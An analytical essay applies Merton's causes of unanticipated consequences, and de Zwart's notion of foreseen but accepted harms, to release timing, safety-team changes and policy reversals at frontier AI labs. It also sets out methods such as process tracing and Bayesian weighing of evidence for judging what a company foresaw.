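# Why deliberate decisions at frontier AI labs go wrong: Merton's five causes of unanticipated consequences

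## Merton's account of why deliberate action misfires

An unanticipated consequence is a result of a deliberate action that the person or organisation taking it did not foresee. Theologians, philosophers and economists had written about such results for centuries, usually in passing and under names like providence or fate. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton tried to analyse them systematically in "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", published in the *American Sociological Review*. He named five causes: ignorance, error, a pressing immediate interest, basic values, and public predictions that change the events they predict.

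Some deliberate decisions by the companies that build the most capable AI models have turned out in ways the companies did not announce and may not have expected. Merton's list suggests possible causes, but he wrote about deliberate action in general. Claiming that ignorance rather than haste explains a particular release, for example, requires evidence about that release.

### What counts as purposive action

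Merton limited his subject to what he called conduct, which is action that involves motives and therefore a choice between alternatives, such as deciding to launch a product in March instead of June. He excluded mere behaviour, such as a sneeze. People often act from habit, with only a hazy idea of what they want, and Merton counted such action as purposive too.

Merton also did not require deliberate action to be rational, and he distinguished rationality from success. In his account, a person acts rationally by choosing the means that, on the available evidence, has the best chance of reaching the goal. Even the best chance may be poor. Suppose a company has two launch plans, one with an 80 per cent chance of going smoothly and the other with a 60 per cent chance. Choosing the first plan is rational, but it will still go badly one time in five. An irrational choice can also succeed, as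 when someone follows a hunch against the evidence and turns out to be right. A bad outcome at an AI company is therefore weak evidence, taken alone, that anyone there decided badly.

An unforeseen result need not be unwelcome. The developers of Viagra were looking for a drug to lower blood pressure, and they discovered its effect on erections during clinical trials. Merton noted that whatever an actor intends is always at least relatively desirable to that actor, even if only as the lesser of two evils, whereas unforeseen results may be good, bad or indifferent. Foreseeing a result is therefore separate from wanting it, and the political scientist Frank de Zwart later built on this distinction by pointing to results that people foresee and allow but do not want.

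Merton thought that formal organisations suit this kind of analysis better than individuals acting separately, because organisations more often put their purposes and procedures into words. AI companies fit this description unusually well. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how it manages catastrophic risks in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and its changelog goes back to version 1.0 in September 2023, so a reader can compare the company's stated purpose at each date with what happened next. The stated purpose may not be the real one. Merton listed two pitfalls of method, the difficulty of establishing what an actor truly intended and the difficulty of showing that the action caused the result at all.

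### The five causes

Ignorance is the plainest of the five causes. The knowledge needed to foresee the result was not available to the actor at the time. Merton did not treat this as a failing, because in practical life people must act before they know enough. Finding out more takes time and effort they need for other things.

In cases of error, the actor had relevant knowledge but misjudged. They may have misread the present situation, wrongly forecast how it would develop, chosen the wrong action or carried out their choice badly. Merton singled out the assumption that an action that worked before will work again, which people fail to examine when they act out of habit.

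Merton used "imperious immediacy of interest" to mean a concern with the immediate result so strong that the actor does not consider any further ones. One of his examples is the investor in Adam Smith's economics, who puts his capital where it will earn him the most and, led by an invisible hand, raises the income of society as a whole without intending to. The same cause also comes up in connection with rushed product launches, but this example shows that its unintended results can be good.

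Basic values also lead people to act without considering the consequences, because they feel that a principle requires the action. Merton took his example from the German sociologist Max Weber's study of the Protestant ethic. Believers who considered hard work and frugality religious duties produced much and consumed little, so they accumulated wealth, which eroded the asceticism that had created it.

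The remaining cause is public forecasts about society. Once a forecast is known, it becomes part of the situation, and people may act on it in ways that prevent it from coming true. Karl Marx predicted that wealth would concentrate and workers' misery would grow. Merton argued that socialist agitation drawing on such ideas helped spread trade unions, and that collective bargaining then slowed the trend Marx had forecast. Astronomers do not have this problem, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

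Merton called these causes factors, and warned that none of them by itself explains any concrete case. A company that releases a model in a hurry may have had no test for the danger that later came to light, misread the results of a test it did run, and cut another short because a competitor was about to launch. Ignorance, error and immediate interest would all have contributed, so it is more useful to ask which causes were present and how much each mattered than to assign the case to one of them. Merton also refused to conclude that planning is always futile or that it is always feasible.

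Commentators disagree on how many causes there are. Adriana Mica's *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (2015) refers to five sources but lists six, with complexity as a separate item between ignorance and error. The publisher's description of Mica's *Sociology as Analysis of the Unintended* (2018) gives ignorance, error and complexity as the usual examples, and mentions neither interests nor values. In his essay, Merton discussed complexity as part of the limits of knowledge, noting that some results depend on so many interacting circumstances that nobody could have predicted them. It seems reasonable to keep it there and count five causes, although more research can cure simple ignorance but may do little against complexity.

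Sociologists' earlier responses to Merton's classification help explain the confusion over how to count its causes. Mica's review found that some accepted the classification, some extended it, some absorbed it into their own schemes, some changed its subject, and some dropped it for a different author's list. They, including Merton himself, made little reference to one another's work. As a result, refinements never accumulated as they did for his better-known idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy, and anyone who applies the 1936 list today has to define its terms anew.

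### How a frontier lab builds and releases a model

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models, meaning models that can each do many kinds of task, such as drafting text, writing software or operating a computer. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, which partly explains why there are so few frontier labs.

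A model gets its abilities from training rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Engineers pass a very large body of text, images or other data through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, known as weights, when the model makes mistakes. The lab then refines the model further in post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent improvement to post-training and to extra computing power at the time of use, so a model's abilities can keep changing late in its development. Abilities also sometimes appear unpredictably. A lab learns much about a model by testing it after it is built.

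OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's path from research to public release into three stages. During research, the company keeps the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to stop it from affecting anything outside. During internal deployment, staff use the model while the company monitors it closely and tests whether it behaves as intended. During external deployment, customers get access and the company adds protections against misuse at scale. Many developers now combine safeguards at several stages, so that if one fails, the others may still prevent harm. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this strategy as defence in depth.

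OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) gives the clearest description of testing before release. The company first runs easily scaled evaluations that measure proxies for a dangerous ability, and it decides in advance what score would suggest that the model may have reached a new tier of risk. A low score can help rule out the danger, but a high score does not establish it, so OpenAI also considers further evidence, including attempts by human experts to draw out harmful behaviour and expensive evaluations by outside parties. It then judges all the evidence together, without a formula. If the risk remaining after safeguards is above the acceptable level, the company does not deploy the model unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough.

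In that procedure, OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. The company thus acknowledges in advance that some abilities may surface only after release. It also writes down why it considers the risk acceptable, including the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Where these documents become public, they provide a dated record of what the company foresaw, which can be used to judge whether a later result was unanticipated in Merton's sense.

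A lab can change or withdraw a model after release if the model runs on the lab's own computers, but it cannot recall weights it has published for anyone to download. With published weights, users can also strip out safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody monitors it.

### Safety teams and safety frameworks

A safety team investigates how a model could cause harm and works to reduce the chance that it does. Its members design evaluations, build safeguards, monitor models in use and advise on whether a model is fit for release. Labs divide this work differently, and the divisions change. In December 2023, OpenAI established a Preparedness team to track and forecast catastrophic risks, and a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company (OpenAI, 2023).

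The people best placed to foresee the result of a release may not be the people who decide on it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Staff have more direct authority in some situations. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes new monitoring tools designed to alert OpenAI's safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the training run or evaluation at once.

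A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which safeguards a model needs at which level of capability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and a lab published the first such policy that September. These policies center on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the lab must tighten security to prevent theft of the model's weights and put stricter controls on what users can get the model to do. Anthropic, for example, set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

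By December 2025 twelve companies had published such policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares their contents. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds. Nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development, which is a more demanding commitment. All twelve contain provisions for updating the policy, so a lab that rewrites its framework may be using a power the framework gave it rather than breaking a promise. Whether the change had results the lab did not foresee is a separate question.

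These documents are partly voluntary and partly required by law. Anthropic (2026) still called its policy a voluntary framework when it released version 3.0. But California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. OpenAI now has two documents. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, while the *Preparedness Framework* sets out its own approach and in places goes beyond the law.

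### Release timing, safety teams and policy reversals

Three kinds of decision at frontier labs are publicly documented in enough detail to test Merton's causes. Each is purposive, since the lab could have done otherwise.

Release timing covers when a lab makes a model available, to whom, and after how much testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that the pace of AI development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk, so immediate interest is an obvious possible cause of mistakes here, though not the only one. Labs also make timing decisions well before a launch, such as OpenAI's two-week halt to training in August 2026. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a lab should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.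 If labs adopt that rule, they will have to justify continuing training in writing, as they already do for releases.

Safety team changes include founding, merging or dissolving a team, moving its members elsewhere, and changing how much influence it has. These decisions affect what a company can later foresee, even when they look administrative, because they determine who looks for problems and who hears about them.

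In a policy reversal, a lab withdraws or weakens a public commitment. The most discussed case is Anthropic's. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, after more than two years under that policy and its successors, Anthropic replaced the policy with a substantially different version.

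## Consequences nobody foresaw and consequences that were accepted

Merton's five causes explain why people fail to foresee a result, so they do not explain harm that a company foresaw and accepted. When a release goes badly, one therefore has to find out whether anybody foresaw the outcome before asking whether ignorance or haste caused it.

### Four terms and a table

A result is intended if the actor aims at it, and anticipated if the actor foresees it. De Zwart (2015) combined these two distinctions in a table with four cells. *Differentiating Unintended Consequences from Unanticipated Ones* (Singh and Kotasthane, 2017) reproduced the table and tried to extend it. A doctor's prescription for a painkiller can have results that fall into three of the cells.

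| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated | The drug relieves the pain | The drug makes the patient drowsy, as the doctor expected |
| Unanticipated | (empty) | The drug causes a reaction that nobody knew about |

When a doctor prescribes a drug knowing that it causes drowsiness, the drowsiness is an accepted consequence. The doctor doesn't want it but thinks the relief is worth more. De Zwart called such results permitted outcomes and thought social scientists had neglected them. Merton's subject includes only the consequences that nobody foresaw, such as an unknown reaction to the drug.

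De Zwart left the cell for intended but unanticipated consequences empty because nobody can aim at a result without having it in mind. Singh and Kotasthane replied that amounts matter as well as kinds. If a policy produces more of its intended benefit than anyone planned, they place the excess in that cell. Their argument holds for a government that wanted as much extra tax revenue as it could get. But if the government aimed at ten billion and received fifteen, it neither aimed at nor foresaw the extra five billion, so the excess was both unintended and unanticipated.

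Long shots are a problem for De Zwart's argument that intended consequences are always anticipated. Someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win but does not expect to, so if "anticipated" meant "expected", a win would be intended but unanticipated. The argument holds only if anticipating a result means seeing it as a real possibility, and by that definition many unlikely harms are anticipated too.

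Singh and Kotasthane also objected that de Zwart treated unintended results as unwelcome. A government that withdraws banknotes to fight tax evasion may be glad if it also pushes people towards digital payments. Merton had allowed for unanticipated consequences that were welcome.

### How Merton's later work blurred the terms

Merton's 1936 essay was about unanticipated consequences, but in the 1968 edition of his book *Social Theory and Social Structure*, he used "unanticipated" and "unintended" as synonyms. By then his question had changed from why an action's results surprise the actor to why a practice persists, which he explained by pointing to its results. He called those results manifest functions if the participants intended them, and latent functions if they neither intended nor recognised them. The Hopi rain dance, for instance, does not bring rain, but it may strengthen the group's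 sense of identity. "Unintended" was the natural word because this kind of explanation depended on what the dancers intended.

Sociologists largely abandoned explanations of this kind but kept the vocabulary. De Zwart's Google Scholar search returned about 110,000 results for "unintended consequences" and about 15,100 for "unanticipated consequences". Merton was more careful by 1998, when he wrote of consequences that were both unintended and unanticipated.

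The confusion matters because readers who see the phrase "unintended consequence" are likely to assume that nobody foresaw the result, and to explain it by ignorance or error. If the actor did foresee it, an explanation has to show why the actor thought it worth allowing. The remedy also changes, because more research does little for a decision maker who already knew.

De Zwart suspected that leaders foresee more than scholars give them credit for. Handbooks on performance management, for example, warn that targets can narrow employees' attention to whatever the organisation measures. De Zwart thought that managers who introduce targets probably know this and accept it, though he conceded that each case needs testing. Such testing matters because even well-informed people can miss consequences that some deliberate thought might have revealed. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and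 colleagues interviewed 20 academic computer scientists about the effects of their inventions on society. The scientists generally thought it important to consider such effects in advance but rarely did so. They had no formal method for it, and academic life rewarded quick progress and publication.

### China's one-child policy and the Vietnam War

In 2010, China recorded about 118 boys born for every 100 girls, compared with a usual figure of about 105. Researchers often call the shortage of girls an unintended consequence of the one-child policy, which was meant to slow population growth. Many families wanted a son, and some of those limited to one child made sure it was a boy. No family was trying to change the national ratio, and probably few thought about it. If the shortage is only the sum of household decisions, the lack of foresight needs no special explanation.

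A government is in a different position, because part of its work is to predict how people will respond to its policies. De Zwart relied on the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who found that the makers of the policy foresaw the imbalance. The authorities kept the subject out of public debate, forbade scholars to study it, and told rural officials to teach villagers that girls were worth as much as boys. The research ban is imperfect evidence, since officials might have imposed it only after the numbers had begun to worsen. Greenhalgh also reported that party propagandists knew rural couples might abandon or even kill baby daughters, which is stronger evidence. Together these findings make a good case that the government accepted the harm, although they do not establish that anyone predicted a ratio of 118 to 100.

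De Zwart also drew on Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on Vietnam policy for the US government and in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war. Ellsberg wrote an essay arguing against the common view that the United States had stumbled into a quagmire, with each president believing that one more step would be enough. According to Kirkus Reviews, he first published the essay in the spring of 1971 and then revised it for a book.

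In *Papers on the War*, Ellsberg (1972) argued that intelligence analysts had repeatedly and correctly warned that the Vietnamese communists would match an American escalation and not give up. To explain why presidents escalated anyway, he proposed a set of decision rules. Above all, a president must not lose South Vietnam before the next election. He should also avoid drastic steps, such as bombing the North or sending combat troops, unless he needs them to prevent that loss. A president who follows these rules does just enough in each crisis to postpone defeat, and the war becomes a stalemate at ever higher levels of force. Ellsberg inferred the rules from what presidents did, not from a written record of them. He also noticed that after each escalation the government's public optimism spread to its internal reports, so leaders could lose sight of a danger they had seen earlier.

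Leslie Gelb, who had directed the task force that produced the Pentagon Papers, thought that Ellsberg "went well beyond the evidence", but he agreed that optimistic reports had not deluded the presidents. Their advisers promised success only if they used the most force proposed, and presidents regularly chose less. In 1964 and 1965, for example, the military chiefs wanted an eight-week air campaign against every target in the North, and Lyndon Johnson approved the targets gradually over four years. Gelb argued that presidents persisted because they considered losing Vietnam unacceptable and hoped that the government in Hanoi would eventually relent. In *The Irony of Vietnam*, a study of decisions from 1946 to 1968, he likewise found that most leaders were realistic and pessimistic about their chances.

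The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., who defended the quagmire view, replied in The New York Review of Books in December 1971. He pointed out that presidents had also received plenty of comforting predictions. Gelb had admitted that most intelligence reports were ambiguous enough to be useful to people who wanted to escalate.

A month later, in a letter to The New York Review of Books, Morton Halperin described what he thought all sides accepted. Leaders, he wrote, did not believe that any step they authorised would bring military victory, but they thought Hanoi would give way once the United States had shown that it would stay. Halperin added that they would have carried on even if they had known how long Hanoi would hold out, because they thought it vital to keep South Vietnam. If he was right, their misjudgement of Hanoi does not explain the policy. The evidence supports the claim that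 presidents had warnings and knowingly risked a long stalemate, but not that they clearly foresaw disaster.

In an organisation, one person may foresee a result that another allows. Ellsberg, in *Learning from Past Disasters, Preventing Future Ones*, recalled working on the policy as a senior staff member without knowing that experts elsewhere in the government had predicted a catastrophe. Similarly, safety staff at an AI company may warn of a result that someone else there allows. De Zwart's table covers only one actor, so it can't show these cases.

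### Why leaders go ahead

De Zwart gave four reasons why leaders permit results they foresee but do not want. They may consider the result a lesser evil, as Gelb thought presidents did when they chose a long war over losing Vietnam. They may be indifferent to it, perhaps because it will harm people whose interests matter little to them. They may gamble that it will not happen. They may also decide that a goal they consider morally important justifies it. De Zwart interpreted British multicultural policy partly in this way. Critics had always warned that it might divide communities, and policymakers accepted that risk in order to recognize different cultures equally.

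Ellsberg's own explanation comes closest to indifference. In *When the Leaders Are the Problem*, he traced the most dangerous practices in national security to top officials' priorities, such as winning re-election and avoiding condemnation for what they had already done.

Motives like these resemble two of Merton's causes, immediate interest and basic values, but in Merton's cases the leader does not consider the further consequences. A president so absorbed in an election that the consequences of a war never come to mind is acting from immediate interest in Merton's sense. A president who thinks about those consequences and decides that the election matters more has accepted them. Both might give the same order for the same motive, so evidence of the motive alone cannot show whether the consequences were overlooked or accepted.

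Calling a result unforeseen makes analysts' work seem more important and spares rulers some of the blame. Nassim Parvin and Anne Pollock, cited by Do and colleagues, argue that talk of unintended consequences can help people "abdicate responsibility" for results they could easily have foreseen. Accusers are tempted to say that a result was foreseen, because after a disaster any old warning can look decisive. A lab's claim that it was surprised and a critic's claim that it must have known therefore both need checking against what the lab's staff wrote before the event.

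### Three hard cases

The following cases are invented. In each of them it is hard to say whether the company foresaw the harm.

Suppose a manager at an AI company suspects that a new model can help people break into computer systems. A one-week test would probably settle the matter, but the manager cancels it because a bad result would force the company to postpone the launch. After the release, criminals use the model for break-ins. It seems better to call this harm accepted than unanticipated, even though the manager did not know that the model could do this. Cancelling the test to avoid a delay makes sense only if the manager thought the test might find something. Nor was this ignorance in Merton's sense, since a week's work would probably have provided the knowledge.

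Ellsberg found a case of deliberate not-knowing in the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's minister in charge of war production. A friend had warned Speer never to visit a certain concentration camp. Speer asked nobody about it because he did not want to know what was happening there, and he later held himself as responsible as if he had known. Ellsberg saw something similar in Vietnam in 1966, when he belonged to a group in Saigon that called for an urgent study of how American bombing and shelling affected civilians. The study never took place. Ellsberg thought this was almost surely because people in the agencies concerned knew it would support ending much of the bombardment.

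The manager's case may not belong in the accepted cell. Suspecting a danger is weaker than foreseeing it, and Speer was writing about responsibility. A person can be responsible for a harm they didn't foresee, because they should have looked. Speer also had a motive to present anything he knew as mere suspicion. An outsider may be unable to tell this manager from one who dropped the test only to save a week, whose case would be one of hurried testing. Without evidence of the manager's reasons, the placement is a guess.

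Suppose a company estimates that releasing a product carries a 2 per cent risk of a large leak of users' private conversations. It releases the product, and the leak happens. If anticipating a result means seeing it as a real possibility, this too is an accepted consequence, of the kind de Zwart called a gamble. The leak does not show that the estimate was wrong, because if fifty companies each took this risk, on average one would have a leak.

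The company arguably did not expect a leak in any ordinary sense. If every danger on a list counted as anticipated, a company could also claim to have anticipated almost anything by writing a very long list. It seems reasonable to count a danger as anticipated only if the people who made the decision weighed it. They may also have weighed it badly. If they thought the risk was small when their evidence pointed to a 20 per cent chance of a leak, they accepted a small risk and, through error, ran a large one.

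Finally, suppose a company expects a few hundred people to use its chatbot to write fraudulent emails, and several hundred thousand do. Singh and Kotasthane would count the underestimated part of the harm as unanticipated. They compare a policy that raises polluting emissions by 0.5 per cent with one that raises them by 75 per cent. A government might accept the smaller increase and refuse the larger, even though the kind of harm is the same. On this approach, the company accepted the fraud it expected, and Merton's causes can explain only its failure to foresee the rest. The Vietnam War fits the same pattern. Gelb thought that leaders expected great difficulty, but that very few imagined what the situation would be like by 1968.

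The weakness of this approach is that it requires a forecast to compare with the outcome. A company that accepted some fraud without estimating how much cannot say afterwards that the amount exceeded its forecast. Harm can also change in kind as it grows. A few hundred fraudsters are a nuisance, but several hundred thousand might make people stop trusting email, and the company may never have considered that result.

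### Whether foreseen harm is more excusable than intended harm

A result's place in the table does not settle how wrong it was to allow it. The principle of double effect, usually credited to Thomas Aquinas, holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* compares two bombers who will kill equal numbers of civilians. One attacks a military target and foresees the deaths, while the other kills the civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. Defenders of the principle hold that only the first may go ahead, and only if the good is large enough to justify the harm. On plausible versions of the principle, the bomber must also try to minimize the harm. Critics such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon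 doubt that a bad intention makes an otherwise permissible action wrong, though they accept that it can show what was faulty in a person's reasoning.

Decisions about risk fit the principle awkwardly. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient intends to expose the patient to a risk, because the operation is the means of saving the patient's life, but does not intend the patient's death. The company that ran a 2 per cent risk of a leak had no use for the risk, so the risk was only a side effect. The company would still have to show, under the principle, that the benefits were large enough and that it had looked for a safer way to obtain them.

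Moral views may also affect how people classify a result. Research by Joshua Knobe, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people are more likely to say that someone intentionally brought about a result if they disapprove of it. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker. An observer may be inclined to say that the person intended the death if the aim was to spare a rare wildflower, but to call the death a side effect if the aim was to save five people. Yet the worker's death does not help to save the flower or the five people. Someone who already disapproves of a lab's decision may similarly be too quick to conclude that the lab intended the harm.

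## How to tell which cause was at work

Before choosing among Merton's five causes, an analyst has to avoid two mistakes Merton warned about: crediting an action with a result it did not cause, and misreading what the actor intended. The first is easy to make about AI companies because they often release similar products around the same time, and the second because they publish flattering reasons for what they do.

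### Whether the action made a difference

Merton defined consequences strictly, as the parts of the later situation that would not have occurred without the action. Courts in the English-speaking world use much the same idea, which lawyers call the but-for test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, a court asks whether the victim would have suffered the same harm but for the defendant's action.

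If fraud rises in the month after a company releases a chatbot, the release may have caused the rise. But criminals may already have had a rival's equally capable chatbot, and fraud might have risen just as much without the new one. In that case, the rise would not be a consequence of the release, and there would be no point in asking whether the company foresaw it.

The test also works for Merton's causes. Because they explain failures of foresight, the analyst asks whether the people in charge would have foreseen the result if a given cause had been absent. Suppose a company skips a week of testing to meet a launch date and releases a model with a dangerous ability. If the skipped tests would have revealed the ability, the hurry made a difference. If nobody yet knew how to test for it, another week would have changed nothing, and ignorance is the better explanation. The answer depends on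 the alternative being compared with the real decision, since six months of extra research might have produced the missing test. The analyst should therefore name the alternative, preferably one that the company considered at the time.

The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the result. If a safety team never ran an important evaluation, and the company's leaders would have ignored a bad score anyway, removing either failure leaves the harm in place, so neither counts as a cause under the test. When two people's actions are each sufficient for a harm, courts set the test aside and hold both liable, but they mostly do not when both people merely failed to act. It seems better to record both failures when explaining a lab's decision, because correcting only one would not have changed the result.

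The test can also count too many decisions as causes. If a company launches a product in March instead of April and a power cut in March takes it offline, the outage would not have happened but for the launch date, even though March was no riskier than April. The law generally does not treat an act as the cause of a harm if the act did not make the harm more probable, and the same restriction makes sense for release dates.

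### What the actor was trying to do

People invent reasons for their actions afterwards. Merton's example was a rider who was thrown from his horse and said he was simply dismounting. Merton suggested checking whether the stated purpose fits the action, the situation and what is generally known about the actor. For instance, a company that says it postponed a launch for safety reasons should have done some safety work during the delay. If its engineers spent those weeks repairing the billing system, the stated purpose looks doubtful.

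A good fit between the stated purpose and the action is weaker evidence than a bad one, because several purposes can fit the same action. The company might have done the safety work and also been glad of the time to repair its billing. A reason the company wrote down before the outcome is stronger evidence than one it gave later, because nobody could have tailored it to the outcome, though the company could still have written it to please investors or regulators.

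### Process tracing

Political scientists use process tracing to explain single events when they cannot compare many similar cases. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's hypotheses. According to James Mahoney, such evidence can help establish that the first event happened, that the outcome happened, and that the first event caused the outcome.

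Collier sorts tests of evidence by whether a hypothesis must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it. The examples in the table are invented and concern the hypothesis that a chief executive foresaw a harm and accepted it.

| Test | If the hypothesis passes | If it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | A colleague remembers that the chief executive seemed worried before the launch |
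| Hoop | Still possible | Ruled out | The chief executive had heard of the danger before approving the launch |
| Smoking gun | Nearly proved | Somewhat weaker | The chief executive wrote before the launch that the harm was likely but worth it |
| Doubly decisive | Nearly proved, and its rivals ruled out | Ruled out | A full recording of the chief executive's deliberations shows whether the harm came up |

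A single piece of evidence is rarely doubly decisive, but an investigator can sometimes get the same effect by combining weaker pieces. Collier illustrates this with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse trainer dies from a blow to the head. Holmes can dismiss a suspicious outsider because only a member of the trainer's household could have drugged the stable boy's curry. The trainer could not have shattered his own skull, so the horse is the remaining suspect, although the direct evidence against it is fairly weak.

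Elimination of this kind is risky with Merton's causes because they can operate together. Proof that a company was in a hurry does not rule out that its staff also misread the test results. In a 2019 addendum, Collier accepted the political scientist Sherry Zaks's point that rival explanations are often compatible. Elimination works better for deciding whether a harm was accepted or unforeseen, because it can't be both, as long as the question is about one decision maker and a harm of a given kind and size.

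The strength of evidence also depends on background knowledge. Holmes finds that the trainer was carrying a surgical knife. If no trainer would normally carry one, the knife nearly proves that he meant to injure the horse, but otherwise it only suggests this. Deleted messages likewise look damning at a company that keeps everything, but mean little at one that automatically deletes all messages after 30 days.

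Collier recommends starting with a timeline. For a release, it would include the dates of the tests, the warnings, the approval and the launch. A warning that arrived the day after the launch is not evidence that anyone accepted the danger when they approved the release, though it may matter for the later decision to leave the model available.

### How much a warning should change one's mind

Bayes' theorem shows how to weigh evidence that falls short of proof. One estimates the odds of one explanation against another before considering the evidence, then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the evidence if the first explanation is true divided by its probability if the second is true.

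Suppose it seems equally likely that a company accepted a harm and that it did not foresee it. An investigator then finds a written warning that the decision maker had read. Such a warning might turn up in 80 per cent of accepted cases. It might also turn up in 20 per cent of unforeseen ones, because people sometimes read a warning without taking it in, or dismiss it as impossible. The calculation is:

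odds of "accepted" = 1 × (0.80 ÷ 0.20) = 4

The odds are now four to one, or a probability of 80 per cent. Imagining 100 cases, 50 of each kind, gives the same result. The investigator would find a warning in 40 of the accepted cases and 10 of the unforeseen ones, so 40 of the 50 cases with a warning are accepted cases. If a thorough search found no warning, the probability would fall to 20 per cent, but outsiders can rarely search that thoroughly.

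The 20 per cent is the weakest assumption, because at a company whose staff write a warning about almost every launch, decision makers will often have read one even when they did not foresee the harm. If the true figure is 60 per cent, the same document raises the probability of acceptance only from 50 to about 57 per cent.

Disagreements like this compound when there are many pieces of evidence. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, imagine a researcher with twelve observations about why a democracy collapsed. Nine favour the researcher's explanation, including a highly incriminating secret memo, and three favour a rival explanation. The researcher considers each ordinary observation five times as probable under the explanation it favours, and the memo fifty times. Starting from even odds, these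 numbers give odds of 156,250 to 1 in favour of the researcher's explanation. A colleague who replaces the five with 1.5 and the fifty with 2 gets about 15 to 1 from the same evidence.

López and colleagues propose counting the observations on each side, because people disagree less about their number than about their strength. By this method, nine observations against three give odds of between about 3 to 1 and 21 to 1, depending on how generously the analyst treats the rival explanation. But a passing remark counts as much as a signed memo unless the analyst weights them differently. The observations should also be independent. If three newspapers report the same leaked warning, counting it three times in the earlier example would turn odds of 4 to 1 into 64 to 1. For decisions at AI labs, the inputs are guesses, so the arithmetic is mainly useful for finding where people disagree.

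### Which sources deserve more weight

A reasonable ranking of the evidence, from strongest to weakest, is documents from before the decision, sworn testimony, a company's own review, leaked accounts, and statements by rivals or former staff. This ranking is only a starting point, since any kind of source can be misleading.

Documents from before a decision come first because their writers did not know how things would turn out, but they can still be wrong. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent the company's independent directors a 52-page memo criticising its chief executive, Sam Altman, whom the board later dismissed. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records his sworn answers about the memo in October 2025. He had relied on a colleague, Mira Murati, for claims about how Altman and another executive left earlier jobs, and had not checked them with the other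 people concerned. He had also believed that he knew Altman's position on whether the model GPT-4 Turbo should go through an internal safety board, but realised in hindsight that he had known it only second-hand.

The memo is therefore better evidence of what the directors had heard than of what had happened. To judge foresight, we often need to know what the decision makers had heard. But Sutskever was also making a case, since he thought the board should dismiss Altman and the directors had asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, which suggests that a company's surviving documents may be quite incomplete.

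Witnesses under oath risk punishment for lying, and the other side's lawyers can question them. But they can still forget or misremember, and their own lawyers can limit what they say. Sutskever often answered that he did not remember, and on his lawyer's instruction he would not say what he had thought his stake in OpenAI was worth.

Witnesses may also have much to gain or lose. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission, and the case went to trial in 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Musk testified that negotiations in 2017 made him start to lose confidence in Altman. Altman testified that he was extremely uncomfortable with Musk's demand for control in those negotiations. Musk owned a competing AI company and wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, while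 Altman stood to lose his job.

A company reviewing its own decision can read internal messages and interview everyone involved. It also chooses which questions to ask and how much to publish, and it may expect lawsuits. Because it has a reason to conclude that nobody could have foreseen the outcome, its admission that staff had given a warning is more credible than its denial.

Leaks vary more in reliability. A leaked document, if genuine, is as good evidence as any other document of the same date, but a leaked description of a meeting is only an anonymous person's recollection. In both cases, the leaker chose what to leave out.

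Rivals gain from a competitor's embarrassment and usually lack direct knowledge. Former staff may have witnessed the decision, but they may also hold a grudge or own shares in the company. One person can belong to several categories. Fortune (2025) describes a court declaration in Musk's lawsuit in which Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher then working for Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to employees. The declaration is worth taking seriously because Markov used to work at OpenAI, but it is also worth corroborating because Anthropic is a rival.

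### Hindsight bias

Anyone studying a failed release already knows that it failed, which makes the failure look more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this tendency, now called hindsight bias, in experiments published in 1975 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted 2003).

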